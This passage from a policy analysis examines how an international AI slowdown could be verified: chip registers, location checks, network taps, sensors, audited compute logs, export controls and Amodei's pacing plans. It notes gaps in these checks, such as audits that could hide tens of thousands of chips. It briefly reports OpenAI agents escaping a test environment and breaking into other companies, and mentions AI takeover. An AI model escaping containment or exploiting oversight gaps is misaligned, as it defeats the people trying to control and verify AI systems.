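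Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit on training falls, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lose the ability to track new ones or supervise declared ones. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate. If every new chip were tracked, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

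Random ownership checks could make that tracking cheap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a verifier confirm the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. If someone had diverted 32,500 of the world's 20.2 million chips, or about 0.16%, inspectors who checked about 1,900 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the diverted chips.

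They would need a complete register of chips to pick from, and a way to tell diverted chips from broken or discarded ones. The Chip Security Act would allow but not require the commerce secretary to keep such a register, and only for exported chips.

### What location checks would contribute

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors would first use owners' declarations, site visits or factory records to establish where the chips are on a given date. Cameras or signals from the chips would then show that nobody has moved them. The signals might be more acceptable to a government with secret data centres, because they don't require inspectors to enter the building and can reveal only a chip's general location.

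Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for an international agreement and found that seven included a register of chip locations. Seven also included on-site inspectors, and three included export controls on AI chips. The dispute over the Chip Security Act was therefore partly about whether to build a way to locate chips, which nearly all of these plans assume.

The same comparison gives some support to Nvidia's warnings, because four of the eight proposals included kill switches. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, but some people who want to limit AI development also want remote shutdown, so a chipmaker could reasonably expect them to ask for it later.

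### Checking what the chips run

A verifier who distrusts the owner can attach monitoring equipment outside the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two kinds that would check each other:

- *Network taps* record the data that chips exchange. The owner declares what the chips are doing, and the verifier compares the records with the traffic that such work should produce. Chips training one large model exchange results constantly, so unexpected traffic could reveal an undeclared run.
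- *Sensors* measure physical signs such as power draw. A rack that is supposedly idle but draws full power is doing something.

The verifier can also rerun part of the declared work on other machines and check whether the results match. If doubt remains, inspectors can cut power to the whole building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such supervision technically sufficient largely because of this last resort. They did not assess whether governments or companies would agree to it.

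In November 2026, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a less intrusive method for companies that want rivals and the public to believe they have slowed down. It has three steps:

1. The company logs every job, with the type of chip and the hours it used.
2. It sorts the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, such as serving customers.
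3. It publishes the shares after an independent auditor has checked them.

In their illustration, 64% of a company's computing power goes to research to make AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. They estimate that if companies capped the research share at 15% from January 2027, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would come about a year later. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up stronger rules.

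Sorting the jobs is difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that a regulator could avoid the problem by counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety research, but would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI.

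According to the supplements to the proposal, the basic version of the audits could not withstand a company determined to cheat, though further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them. It would need only 32,500 to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Such an audit could show that a company had broadly slowed down, but it could not rule out a single forbidden run.

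| What inspectors need to know | Method | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Tracking from the factory | Feasible because suppliers are few, but the Chip Security Act requires no register |
| Where declared chips are | Signal delay | Prototype and Nvidia software; no large trial against owners who cheat |
| Whether hidden clusters exist | Satellites, records and informants | Reliable only above about 10 megawatts |
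| What a cooperative company runs | Audited logs | Detailed proposal; the basic version is easy to cheat |
| What a distrusted owner runs | Network taps, sensors and reruns | Research designs |

Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information voluntarily. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it gave a snapshot of how it divides its computing power and said outside evaluators would monitor such figures.

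### The July letter and Amodei's November plan

Employees of frontier developers raised the question of verification in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies.

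A week later, 1,134 people who worked at companies building frontier models, including Amodei, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wanted countries to coordinate on building tools to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) explained that someone would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

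In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work on such tools led by the US government. The letter's signatories requested the means to slow down and did not propose a particular rule about chips. The Chip Security Act could not provide those means, because many of the signatories' employers train their models in the United States, where the act would not apply.

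Amodei's plans rely mainly on people rather than chips to check American companies. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

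Amodei had earlier considered a cap on the computing power companies use for capabilities research. By November he preferred to stop models that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A regulator would enforce that rule by testing models, without needing to count chips. It would still have to know that a company had shown it every model, and audited records of computing power would help with that.

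OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, another measure that does not count chips. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable while staying within a loss limit.

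Chips matter more in the international part of Amodei's plan, which combines coordination with China on safety with continued export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the November essay asked for three bills: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Amodei had not named the Chip Security Act in June. The bills would help keep China behind, but they would not show whether China was honouring an agreement to slow down. To check this, the two countries would need network taps, sensors or inspectors in each other's data centres, which are the least developed verification methods.

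Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to put it into effect. That was a fair description of the field in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that they might have to slow down, but not on what to measure or who would enforce a limit.

### Whether export controls reduce the risk of catastrophe

Supporters argue that if the controls keep the United States well ahead, its companies can stop to test their models without losing the lead to China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that favouring the controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he was most concerned about a race between equally matched countries.

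There is also a practical argument for concentrating chips in a few countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that fewer governments would then have to take part in an agreement. If nearly all large clusters were in the United States, allied countries and China, negotiators would not need the consent of a hundred other governments.

Extra time is useful only if developers use it for safety. For most of the period since 2022, there was little sign that export controls had led American companies to slow down. The first evidence appeared in autumn 2026. Parekh reports that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. The law Amodei proposed would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its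 most capable models in September. These are real sacrifices, but six weeks is short compared with the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped export controls could secure.

Slowing AI development in the US might shrink its lead over China by less than it seems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The argument is strongest if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, as Anthropic says they do.

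Critics reply that the controls make the race worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea of compute governance, and criticises the belief that the first country to build human-level AI will win everything. Bauschard asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

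Bauschard's last question is a serious problem for the case for controls, because a lead over China protects nobody from an American model that escapes its developer's control. Events in 2026 give less support to the claim that controls prevent cooperation. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while still banning Blackwell chip sales there. A hotline would require much less of either country than inspections would, so this shows only that the controls did not rule out modest cooperation.

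A related objection is that controls push China towards chips that no foreigner can inspect. An American server can't verify a Huawei chip's location unless Huawei builds in a suitable key and China allows the check. Tracking features could also push China towards its own chips, since Chinese officials cited them when they questioned Nvidia about the H20. The problem is limited for now because Huawei makes few chips, but it will grow if China expands production.

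An agreement would still be possible with Chinese-made chips. Inspectors would need China's consent to enter its data centres no matter who had made the hardware. Equipment attached outside the chips might work on any brand, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether it would work in every case. A hidden chip factory would also be larger and easier to find than a hidden data centre.

Smuggling may be a bigger obstacle. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate could support about 20 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Under an agreement, China would first have to declare its chips, including those that buyers obtained in breach of American law. The United States would probably have to promise not to punish the owners, or many of the chips would stay hidden.

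Other writers doubt that chips should be the main focus. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a forum post, argued this about policies to expand or move chip manufacturing. A note added after a discussion with the researcher Erich Grunewald said that export controls probably would matter. Karpf focused on institutions, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and for that reason did not want Amodei to set the pace.

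Karpf's objection also applies to chip safeguards. Data about chips is useful only to an agency with the staff to investigate it and the power to stop a training run. BIS had little money for enforcement and no authority over AI training within the United States. But a well-funded regulator without data about chips would have to trust companies to tell it what they were training.

### A chipmaker's power to delay safeguards

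If Congress had included the original Chip Security Act in the December 2025 defence bill, location checks would have become compulsory around June 2026. If the June 2026 version passed at the end of that year, exporters would have until the end of 2027 to adopt some kind of safeguard, which might only be an inspection.

It is unclear how much of this 18-month delay the industry caused, because House members began to relax the deadlines before the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, and Congress often takes years to pass a bill. The administration, like the industry, also disliked the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act. But Nvidia could not stop the White House from restricting the H20 in April 2025 or remote access in November 2026. Its influence in Washington therefore seems to depend on the president's support.

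Nvidia also has power that does not depend on politicians. It controls the firmware and secret keys in its chips, so any check based on them needs its cooperation. It had location software by December 2025 but made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds only at the end of November 2026, amid the Megaspeed scandal. American law did not prevent Nvidia from doing this earlier. The delay of almost a year is the clearest evidence that a dominant chipmaker can hold up a safeguard, and the announcement showed how quickly it can introduce one when it wants to.

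Limits on training could threaten chipmakers much more than location checks do. Nvidia earned very little from China in 2026, and the rest of its revenue depended largely on customers expanding their computing power. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas limits based on a model's abilities would not. Larsen and Dean's proposal would also leave existing chips in use, because companies would move them from research to serving customers. A law capping the total number of chips a developer could use would give Nvidia a far stronger reason to fight than it had in 2025.
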